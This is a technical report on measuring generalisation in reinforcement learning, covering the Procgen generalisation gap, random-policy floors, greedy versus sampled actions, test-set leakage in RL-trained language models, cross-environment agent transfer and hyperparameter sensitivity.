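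The reference return looks wrong. In one pole-balancing task, SAC's average gap is −305.54 with a standard deviation of 0.00, which means that SAC scored the same at all 20 values, including the one it trained with. Its gap should therefore be zero. All 30 pairs of gaps and ratios in the results fit a single training return of about 694, whatever the algorithm or task, so the calculation seems to have compared every agent with that figure instead of its own training return. Ranking algorithms by such a gap is the same as ranking them by test return.

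### How often the two measures disagree

Raileanu and Fergus give training and test returns for seven methods on each of the 16 Procgen games, averaged over ten runs. Two methods often have lower returns in training than in test, in one case 2.6 against 27.9, which suggests that something is wrong with their training figures, so the comparison below leaves them out. The other five are PPO, PPG, UCB-DrAC (which trains on altered versions of the screen image), and the paper's own DAAC and IDAAC. DAAC and IDAAC use separate networks to choose actions and to predict future returns, because predicting returns makes a network more likely to memorise individual levels.

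The method with the highest test return also has the smallest gap in only four of the 16 games, and in one of those four it ties for the highest test return. The five methods form ten pairs per game, or 160 in all. Leaving out the 15 pairs that tie on either measure, the method with the higher test return also has the larger gap in 60 of 145 pairs (41%), so the two measures rank those pairs in opposite orders. This percentage is approximate, because many of the differences are too small to establish with ten runs.

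| Game | Method | Training return | Test return | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | PPG | 9.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| CaveFlyer | UCB-DrAC | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Leaper | PPG | 9.3 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Leaper | UCB-DrAC | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Plunder | IDAAC | 24.6 | 23.3 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| Plunder | PPO | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The reversal is clear in CaveFlyer, where the differences are well beyond the variation between runs. In Leaper, the difference in test return is clear, but the difference in gap could be due to chance. In Plunder, PPO has the smallest gap of the five methods and also the lowest test return. Its gap is small because its training return is low too. Using the ratio instead of the gap corrects the order in Plunder, but not in the other two games.

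These pairs are real versions of agents A and B, so we can work out how harsh a shift would have to be before the method with the smaller gap had the higher return. k would have to exceed 2.2 in CaveFlyer and 7.2 in Leaper. In Plunder, both returns would reach zero before that happened. The threshold in the invented example was lower, at 1.4, which favoured agent B.

The gap is more useful for finding out why one method beats another. In Climber, PPG and IDAAC both score 10.2 in training, but IDAAC scores 8.3 in test and PPG only 2.8, so PPG does worse because it transfers less well to new levels. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained agents only on recordings of Procgen play. When the recordings mixed expert and weaker play, all the methods had similar average gaps, but behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded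 actions, had the best test return because it learned the training levels better. When the recordings came only from experts, two methods based on transformers, the type of network used in language models, came close to behavioural cloning on the training levels but fell well behind on new ones.

Kirk and colleagues would use the gap to break ties in test return and to inform users who care more about a dependable return than about the highest expected one. PPO and DAAC tie on Maze, each with a test return of 5.5. Their training returns are 9.1 and 6.6 respectively, so the gap favours DAAC.

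When test returns are equal, however, the agent with the smaller gap always did worse in training. Choosing it makes sense only if a small drop in return on the test predicts a small drop in deployment. If deployment multiplies both agents' gaps by the same factor, DAAC will earn a higher return than PPO when deployment is harsher than the test, and a lower one when it is milder. Someone who could add thousands of training levels might also prefer PPO, since more levels would probably narrow its gap.

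## What a reported gap depends on

PPO and DAAC tie at 5.5 on Maze, but a policy that cannot see the maze scores 5. Cobbe and colleagues used this blind policy to set Procgen's minimum scores, and it presumably scores that high because some of the mazes are tiny. A score of 5.5 therefore doesn't show that either agent has learned to solve about half of all new mazes, and using the gap to break the tie means choosing between two agents that barely outperform a blind one.

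In a September 2026 study, Keshari argues that researchers should compare every gap with a random floor, the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. They should measure this floor on the same levels and in the same way as the agent's return, which takes only minutes. The study also examines several testing choices that can change a gap and that researchers rarely discuss.

### The design of the study

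Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, in the easy setting. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the standard 25 million. Each game had six training runs, three with the usual IMPALA network and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. Keshari also trained agents for the full 25 million steps on three of the games, with 18 runs for StarPilot, 6 for FruitBot and 12 for Heist.

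After training, each agent played on its training levels and on 100 held-out levels. Keshari drew levels from each set three times and ran 128 episodes per draw, so each agent's average on each set comes from 384 episodes. The random policy played the same draws.

### Two ways to choose an action

PPO's network gives a probability for each of Procgen's 15 actions. At test time, the agent can either sample from these probabilities, as it does in training, or always take the most probable action, called greedy selection. The two rules hardly differ when one action has a probability of 99%. But if "left" has 30% and "right" has 28%, the sampling agent goes left and right about equally often, while the greedy agent always goes left.

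Keshari tested the same trained networks under both rules. These are the returns on held-out levels after 8 million steps:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
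| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the agent digs through dirt to collect diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. The trained agents score 5.93, about five times the floor, when they sample their actions, but only 0.60, about half the floor, when they always take the most probable action. This reversal occurs in all six runs, so a researcher who tested only the most probable action would conclude that training had made the agents worse than random.

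Greedy selection does better in all six FruitBot runs and five of the six BossFight runs but makes no clear difference in StarPilot, so no single correction converts one rule's scores into the other's.

The gap also depends on whether agents sample their actions or choose them greedily. On Miner's training levels, agents score 7.48 with sampling and 1.21 with greedy actions, and the gaps are 1.55 and 0.61 respectively. The greedy gap is smaller only because the greedy agents do no better than random, even on the training levels.

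### Why the most probable action can be worse than a random one

A greedy agent gets stuck if its preferred action leads back to the same position, because it will repeat that action until time runs out. But an agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else. One team in a 2020 Procgen competition ran into this problem, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021). The team thought full sampling was too random and killed the agent early, so it sharpened the action probabilities to favour likelier actions without making them certain, and scores improved in every game.

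Ghosh and colleagues studied the same problem in a simpler task, in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name it. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. When a DQN agent got a new picture wrong, it kept repeating the same answer. Two modified agents matched it in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

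Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a new picture shows a shirt and 20% confident that it shows a coat. If it always says "shirt", it never finishes in a fifth of cases. If it has no memory and says "shirt" with probability q, then

expected number of guesses = 0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q)

The average number of guesses is lowest at q = 2/3, where it is 1.8. Ghosh and colleagues show that, for this task, the best policy without memory gives each label a probability proportional to the square root of the agent's confidence in it. Here √0.8 is twice √0.2, so q = 2/3. An agent that could remember its first guess would need only 1.2 guesses on average.

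Another explanation Keshari considers is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three different actions all move the agent left. If each has a probability of 12%, an agent that samples goes left 36% of the time, but a greedy agent will prefer a different action that has a probability of 20%. To test this explanation, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the largest total. In Miner, this changed the kind of action chosen on 38% of steps, but the return fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Split probabilities are therefore probably not the main cause. Getting stuck is more likely, though Keshari did not test it directly.

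The two rules tend to differ most when a policy's probabilities are spread widely. Entropy measures this spread, from 0 when one action is certain to ln 15, or about 2.71, when all 15 actions are equally likely. High entropy does not reliably show that an agent has not finished learning. A cut-off of 2.0 would flag six of the eight games, but in four of those the sampled policy clearly beats the random floor. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy in each game came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects.

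### Heist: a large gap at chance level

The Heist agents are the clearest case for measuring the floor. (Because of rounding, some gaps here and below differ by 0.01 from the subtraction.)

| Policy | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| 8 million steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 8 million steps, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 25 million steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
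| 25 million steps, greedy | 3.55 | 0.92 | 2.62 |

After 25 million steps, the sampled agents complete about twice as many training levels as random play, but slightly fewer held-out levels. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in held-out return runs from −0.73 to +0.44, so the agents could be slightly better than random play on held-out levels, slightly worse, or no different.

The floor makes it possible to split the gap into three parts:

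gap = (training return − training floor) + (held-out floor − held-out return) + (training floor − held-out floor)

3.94 = 3.40 + 0.15 + 0.39

The first part, 3.40, is how much better than random the agents became on their 200 training levels. The second is how much worse than random they did on new levels, which is small enough to be noise. The third is the random policy's own gap, which is also within sampling error. So most of the 3.94 measures learning on the training levels, and the agents showed no measurable improvement on new levels.

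The same problem affects comparisons between gaps. On Heist, the usual network has a gap of 4.47 and the multi-scale variant has a gap of 3.41, a statistically significant difference. Their held-out returns are 2.67 and 3.34, one a little below the floor and the other a little above it. Keshari calls the difference a real measurement but weak evidence about generalisation. To a reader who doesn't know the floor, it would look like good evidence that the variant generalises better.

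Agents other than Keshari's also get chance-level scores on Heist. Raileanu and Fergus give detailed scores for seven methods, all of which had held-out Heist returns between 2.5 and 3.5. Raileanu and Fergus drew their test levels differently from Keshari, so comparing these returns with Keshari's chance score is only approximate.

An agent trained on 200 levels can nevertheless do much better. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained ten networks to maximise reward and another to visit as many different states as possible. At test time, their agent, ExpGen, takes an action if enough of the ten networks agree on it (eight on Heist). Otherwise it explores for a few steps and checks again. ExpGen scored 9.4 on the training levels and 7.4 on new ones, compared with 4.5 and 3.5 for IDAAC. IDAAC's gap is half the size, 1.0 against 2.0, but its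 return on new levels is close to Keshari's floor, while ExpGen's is more than twice the floor.

### The same game with different training settings

Keshari's longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16. PPO collects a batch of experience from all the copies before each update, so the longer runs had more experience but fewer updates, about 381 instead of 1,953. These are the sampled results for the other two games:

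| Game | Steps | Copies | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 8 million | 16 | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| StarPilot | 25 million | 256 | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 |
| FruitBot | 8 million | 16 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 256 | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 |

With the new settings, StarPilot's gap goes from practically zero to clearly positive, so PPO has no single gap on StarPilot. The gap widens in FruitBot too, but held-out return rises by about half in StarPilot and falls in FruitBot. Someone who saw only the gaps would think the new settings had harmed generalisation in both games.

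The comparison cannot separate the effects of longer training and more copies of the environment. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that PPO sometimes stops improving because its batches no longer give a good enough estimate of the true objective. More copies can fix this, and with more than a million, their agents kept improving up to a trillion steps. Some of Keshari's agents may therefore have done badly at 8 million steps partly because 16 copies were too few.

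### Checkpoints, levels and statistical tests

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment in training. Keshari tested the final checkpoint of every run, but many researchers report a running average of recent episodes, collected while the network is still changing. If an agent's return falls from 8 to 4 halfway through the averaging period, the reported figure will be about 6, although no version of the agent scored 6.

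Machado and colleagues nevertheless recommend a running average for Atari, because they want agents that keep performing well while they learn. They object more strongly to reporting the best policy found during training. This hides collapses in performance, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high unless someone retests that policy. The 2020 Procgen competition had a similar bias, since it gave each finalist the best score from three trials. Keshari prefers to measure a gap at a fixed checkpoint, because the result then describes one policy.

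The gap also depends on which levels are drawn. Unless the researcher sets a seed, Procgen draws a different subset each time, so testing the same agent twice gives different results. In Heist, where the return on a level is either 10 or 0, the mean return of an agent that completes 30% of levels has a standard error of about 0.4 points over 128 episodes.

This was enough to change one of Keshari's conclusions. The multi-scale network had a better held-out return on Heist than the usual network, but whether the difference was significant depended on the draw, with p-values ranging from 0.028 to 0.27 across the three. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) The difference in gap was significant on all three draws, so the held-out return was the less stable measure here.

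The choice of statistical test also matters. If a researcher tests eight games separately with a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third, even if there is no real effect. Keshari used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the eight p-values to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on. In BigFish, the sampled agents' held-out return is more than three times the floor, and all six runs are above it. This result counts as better than random under a simpler test without the correction, but it is inconclusive under the stricter test, partly because the two networks' scores differ so much. Keshari fixed the tests in a written plan after seeing some initial results, and so does not describe the study as pre-registered.

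### What researchers' code does

Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the original benchmark, Wang and colleagues' work on blended images, and Raileanu and Fergus's DAAC.

- Eleven of the twelve test on held-out levels. The exception is the code for PPG, which trains on the full distribution of levels.
- All eleven sample actions when they test PPO and similar agents.
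- In nine of the eleven, the code that runs the test never states this choice. Three inherit it from a default setting and six from the procedure that collects training experience.
- Six of the eleven, including the original benchmark, report test returns as running averages taken during training.

Each project measures training and test return the same way; measuring them differently would have made its gap meaningless. Sampling is a sensible choice, since it tests the policy that PPO trained. Keshari does not say that any published figure is wrong, and did not check whether the running averages differ much from tests of a final checkpoint. The concern is that most of these researchers seem to have inherited a rule that can change a score severalfold.

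Keshari's recommendations for reporting a gap are as follows:

- Test a fixed checkpoint.
- State how the agent chooses actions, and use the same rule on training and test levels.
- Set a seed for every random draw, including the choice of levels.
- Measure the random floor on both sets of levels, with the same code and the same draws.
- Choose the statistical tests before the analysis, and correct for the number of games.
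- If a policy has high entropy, check it against the floor before concluding that it has failed to learn.

Most of this also applies to researchers who report only test return. Miner's greedy score of 0.60 and Heist's sampled score of 3.00 are both test returns, and both are misleading without the floor. These researchers also need to report the action rule, the checkpoint and the draw of levels. Only the measurements on the training levels, including the floor there, are specific to the gap.

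### How far the findings reach

The agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on Procgen's normalised scale on held-out levels after 8 million steps. The small training budget does not fully explain this. Mohanty and colleagues report that the competition's generalisation track also allowed 8 million steps and 200 levels, and that the winning entry averaged 0.61 over 20 games, against 0.20 for the organisers' PPO baseline. Keshari's code also left out the usual rescaling of rewards, which probably lowered some scores. Stronger agents might show smaller differences between sampling and greedy selection. In Heist, however, the main findings held after the longer training. The greedy agents still scored below the floor on new levels, and the sampled agents were still indistinguishable from it.

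Six runs per game were too few to be sure of the moderate effects in BigFish and BossFight. The study also covers only one algorithm, PPO, and half of Procgen's games, all in the easy setting. PPO's training includes a small bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out, so algorithms without that bonus may be less sensitive to the action rule.

Beating a random policy is also a low standard, as Keshari acknowledges, and a blind policy often meets it. In CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, the blind policy scores 5 and the random policy scores 3.28. Keshari's Dodgeball agents scored 1.09, significantly above the random policy's 0.47 but below the blind policy's 1.5.

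## When the gap disappears in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Keshari's agents had no information about Procgen when they started training. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text that may include the test questions.

The usual method trains the model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a numerical solution. In this report's terms, the question is the context, each word or piece of a word that the model writes is an action, and the return is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same question from the model, then makes those with above-average returns more likely and the others less likely. The training split is the set of questions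 the model is trained on, and the test split is a separate set from the same collection. For example, the official training split of the MATH benchmark contains 7,500 of its 12,500 competition problems. Some researchers also delete training questions that nearly duplicate a test question, as in *PAIR* (2026).

### The oracle performance gap

*Rethinking RL Evaluation*, which first appeared in October 2025, compares two models on the same test questions. One has trained on the training split, and the other, the oracle, has trained on the test questions themselves. If P is a model's accuracy on the test split, the oracle performance gap is

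OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

The OPG compares two models' scores on the same set of questions. It therefore isn't distorted by differences in difficulty between the splits, as the ordinary generalisation gap can be, since that gap compares one model's scores on two different sets. An OPG near zero means that training on the test questions gave little or no advantage.

The researchers used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. Besides MATH, they used GSM8K (grade-school word problems), DeepScaler (about 40,000 maths problems) and HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams). They trained models with GRPO and, for comparison, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In the table, "train" and "oracle" are percentages of test questions answered correctly. They trained the SFT "train" models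 on worked solutions written by another model.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | RL train | RL oracle | RL OPG | SFT train | SFT oracle | SFT OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% | 31.02 | 40.00 | 22.45% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% | 64.82 | 68.05 | 4.75% |
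| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% | 22.57 | 27.03 | 16.50% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% | 41.22 | 54.96 | 25.00% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.01% |

The OPG is large for SFT and close to zero for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning OPG also stayed small with another algorithm, another model family (0.16% for Llama-3-8B on MATH) and three more question-answering datasets.

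The contrast with SFT is weaker than it looks, because 15 of the 16 SFT scores in the table are no higher than the model's score before training. The SFT gap therefore mostly shows which kind of training harmed performance less.

The reinforcement learning oracle is also weak. In the paper, it serves as an upper bound on what memorisation could achieve, but the 3B model still gets 35% of the MATH test questions wrong after training on them. That training raised its accuracy by only 2.4 points, which leaves little room for a gap.

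The share of the oracle's improvement that the ordinary model matches is more informative. On HeadQA, the 7B oracle gains 23.4 points and the ordinary model gains 23.0, or 98% as much. This is the paper's best evidence, because the improvement is large and hardly any of it depends on having seen the test questions. On GSM8K, the ordinary 3B model matches only 81% of the oracle's gain, although its OPG is 1.07%.

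### What could make the gap vanish

The researchers conclude that the training and test splits share so much structure that testing on unseen questions no longer distinguishes strong generalisation from weak. Several other explanations fit a near-zero OPG equally well, so distinguishing between them requires other tests.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The splits share structure | Accuracy holds on new questions of the same kind and falls when the kind changes |
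| The model really generalises | Accuracy also holds on questions that differ in kind |
| The model met the test questions in pretraining | It can complete a test question from a fragment, and does worse on questions written later |
| Training mainly teaches the form of the task | A few training questions are enough, and an untrained model catches up after brief practice |

Some of the paper's results support the last explanation. Training on a tenth of HeadQA's training split raised the 7B model from 52.24% to 72.94%, most of the way to its final 75.20%. On GSM8K, however, a tenth of the questions barely improved the same model (88.40% to 88.76%), while the full split raised it to 91.72%.

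Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested the idea more directly. They gave models a short course of reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's questions without answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. When the models practised on only half of a 500-question MATH test set, accuracy on the other half was nearly the same. In reported scores, a group of specially trained models led their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 27 points. That lead almost disappeared after all the models, including the base model, had practised. One model, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger one, kept a consistent advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task, but their base model had probably seen many of these questions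 before.

### Questions the model has already met

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in the same MATH test set and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B in 21.2%, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, none of the three did so for any question.

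*Rethinking RL Evaluation* dismisses leakage because the trained models clearly outperform the untrained ones. This does not rule leakage out, since reinforcement learning can make a model better at retrieving what it has memorised. Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH score, but on freshly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards gave steady improvement. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), training with incorrect rewards substantially raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B but not that of Llama-3.1-8B or an OLMo 2 model. However, the paper suggests that Qwen3-8B may rely less on leaked answers.

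Leakage probably explains some of the near-zero gaps on MATH, but it is a poorer explanation for Llama-3-8B, because a closely related model could rarely complete the questions.

It helps to study a model whose training data is public. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested OLMo 2 models, which had met GSM8K's training questions but not its test questions. These are the accuracies after reinforcement learning, in percent, with the ordinary generalisation gap:

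| Model | GSM8K training questions | GSM8K test questions | Gap | GSM1K, a similar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.18 | 74.27 | 5.91 | 66.56 |
| 13B | 85.73 | 81.02 | 4.71 | 74.85 |
| 32B | 90.12 | 87.64 | 2.48 | 82.38 |

So an ordinary gap remains where we would expect almost none based on the OPG. Reinforcement learning may not have caused it, since versions of the same models with only supervised fine-tuning also had gaps of 3.73, 5.83 and 4.33 points.

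Other work does find overfitting during reinforcement learning itself. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares normal GRPO with a version that regularly discards most of the change to the model's weights. Normal training earned much higher rewards on the training questions but was only marginally better on the test questions. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model's answers to questions it was trained on become unusually alike. Two models can therefore have the same test accuracy even though one was trained on the test questions.

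### Fresh questions, and questions of another kind

Researchers can rule out memorised questions by inventing new ones. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), language models learned to answer questions by searching a fictional world. They did about as well in a newly generated world of the same size, and only slightly worse in one ten times larger. Knowing the facts of the first world could not have helped, so the models had learned a way of searching that worked in other worlds. The models therefore generalised, although the new worlds came from the same generator as the first.

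The gap can reappear when the test asks a different kind of question from training. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which *Rethinking RL Evaluation* also used. They gave the model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked for two inputs that would each produce a given output. After reinforcement learning on 18 functions, the model scored about 90% on six unseen functions. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the questions asked for three to six inputs, but fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

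The model also worked backwards through the function in 85% of its answers to the familiar kind of question, but in less than half of its answers on the three hardest sets. In the rest, it guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space. Adding training questions with only one possible answer restored much of the lost accuracy, so the hard questions were not simply beyond the model. The model would have scored 90% on an ordinary split, which would have hidden the problem. This result is the best support for the view that shared structure makes a test too easy, because the model is unlikely to have seen these questions before.

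Reinforcement learning does not always beat SFT either. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models on questions about probabilities in networks of causes and effects, then tested them on networks not used in training. When training and test questions were of the same type, reinforcement learning beat SFT on two of the three types, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The 3B models reasoned too poorly before training to learn much from the rewards.

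### Harder, stranger and counterfactual tests

The researchers behind *Rethinking RL Evaluation* propose three tests that might reveal what the usual split hides.

The researchers sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. The five 7B models had nearly equal averages across all levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the model trained on them scored 64%, while the model trained on the easiest scored 52%, the same as before training. The researchers sensibly recommend reporting each level separately. However, the 64% is a score on the model's own training problems. On separate test problems, the two models scored 52.5% and 50.0%, which is probably a difference of one question because the scores move in steps of 2.5 points. The corresponding 3B models differed more, at 47.5% and 32.5%.

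The researchers selected 2,000 closely related problems for training, using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then tested the trained models on five sets of 80 problems, each set less similar to the training problems than the last. The 7B model gained 7.25 points over its untrained version on the nearest set but lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3B model's results ran from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. The steady decline is fairly convincing, but the losses amount to two or three questions, too few to show that training did harm.

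In the last test, each problem states a false rule and asks the model to follow it. One says that speed is time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours. The correct answer under that rule is 1/60, but the model answered 60. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on normal problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the 3B model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The researchers think the models are reciting instead of reasoning. They did not test the untrained models on the altered problems, so the result does not show whether reinforcement learning strengthened or weakened this habit.

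### Agents in environments they have not seen

Language models also act as agents that shop on simulated websites, search for information or carry out household tasks in a text-based world. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) uses "unseen" to mean new tasks within the household simulator ALFWorld, where the agent's actions work as before. A stricter test puts the agent in a different environment, with different actions and feedback.

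In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured transfer within and across five environments, using 3B and 7B models. Transfer within an environment was strong. For example, training the 7B model on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer across environments was weak, since training in one environment raised the 3B and 7B models' scores there by about 51 and 41 points on average, but raised their scores in the other four by only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

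Training in one environment sometimes lowered a model's score in another. The 7B model's shopping score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list. A test on new BabyAI tasks would not have revealed this, because those tasks supply the list too.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) also saw scores rise in the training environment but fall in unseen environments as training went on. Superficial similarity between environments did not reliably predict transfer. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's tasks look much more like laboratory work. Adding irrelevant details to agents' observations during training improved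 transfer.

Some developers report much broader gains. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), reinforcement learning on command-line data alone raised scores in three other domains by 5.0 to 11.8 points, compared with 14.2 in the training domain. But that model was learning to predict an environment's responses, not to act in it. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on more than 100,000 coding tasks, alongside other kinds of agent tasks, and reports improvements in other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Xi and colleagues trained small models in one environment at a time, so the scale or variety of the training could explain the difference.

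## How sensitive reinforcement learning is to its hyperparameters

Hyperparameters, like the amount and variety of training, can make two teams' results differ. They are settings that a researcher picks before training and that the agent does not learn. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. By one count, PPO has 24 hyperparameters, not including those that determine the shape of its networks.

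Kirk and colleagues describe reinforcement learning algorithms as brittle because their performance can vary greatly with tuning and with the task. They give this as a reason to look beyond test return. If an algorithm reaches its benchmark score only after its developers have tried hundreds of settings, that score may be a poor guide to its performance on a new problem. Tuning is also hardest where generalisation matters most, because an engineer who tunes a robot's policy in a simulator can't tune it for conditions that nobody can try out in advance.

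Kirk and colleagues suggest that when results are sensitive to hyperparameters, we may care more about the generalisation gap than about test return. But the gap is also measured on agents trained with particular hyperparameters, so this sensitivity is a reason to prefer the gap only if tuning affects it less than it affects test return.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an algorithm whose hyperparameters have not been set from a "fully-specified algorithm", in which every hyperparameter has a value. They compare the first to a species of rat, the second to a subspecies, and a single trained agent to one rat. Researchers measure individual agents but usually want to draw conclusions about the algorithm across hyperparameter settings.

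### Small changes with large effects

Much of the concern goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). They tested public implementations of well-known algorithms on simulated bodies that learn to move, such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, changing one setting at a time. The table shows average returns over five runs with a small policy network (two layers of 64 units) and a larger one (layers of 400 and 300 units). TRPO is the predecessor of PPO.

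| Algorithm | Body | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Hopper | 2,790 | 61 |
| PPO | HalfCheetah | 2,201 | −1,180 |
| TRPO | Hopper | 2,674 | 2,980 |
| DDPG | HalfCheetah | 4,198 | 5,579 |

The larger network made PPO perform much worse but helped the other two algorithms. Henderson and colleagues found that each PPO update changed the policy about 33 times as much with the larger network, and they suggest that other settings, such as the learning rate, may need to change with network size. The score of 61 is therefore fair for one fully specified version of PPO, but it would be very misleading as a measure of PPO in general.

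The choice of code mattered too. Three implementations of TRPO, all with the small network, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. In another test, the researchers multiplied every reward by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. DDPG still failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the constant was below 0.01.

All these agents were tested in the environments they had trained in. The experiments therefore showed that training return is sensitive to hyperparameters, but did not measure how hyperparameters affect test return or the generalisation gap.

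### The same settings, different results

Even with every hyperparameter fixed, two runs can end very differently. Patterson and colleagues attribute this to agents starting with different random weights and then having different experiences. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got average learning curves that differed significantly. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, so one striking split shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often they do.

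Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the variation on a much larger scale. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, without changing the settings between runs. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed.

If each run has a 30% chance of failing, a researcher who does five runs has about a 17% chance of seeing no failures (0.7⁵) and about a 16% chance of seeing three or more. So one researcher could honestly report that PPO solves the task, and another that it usually fails.

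The usual error bars can hide this. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the runs remain just as spread out. The standard deviation avoids this problem but can still mislead when runs fall into two clusters. Suppose 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 193 to 927 and leaves out every failed run.

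Tanaka and Mahmood instead report the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the range of possible scores:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum − minimum)

They used it to compare PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The spread is also small when every run fails, so the comparison of spreads covers only the 21 tasks on which every algorithm's 95th percentile run scored at least 200 out of 1,000. The median scores cover all 48 tasks in the suite.

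| Algorithm | Training steps | Median run, % of range | Spread, % of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.7 | 18.2 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.8 | 12.0 |

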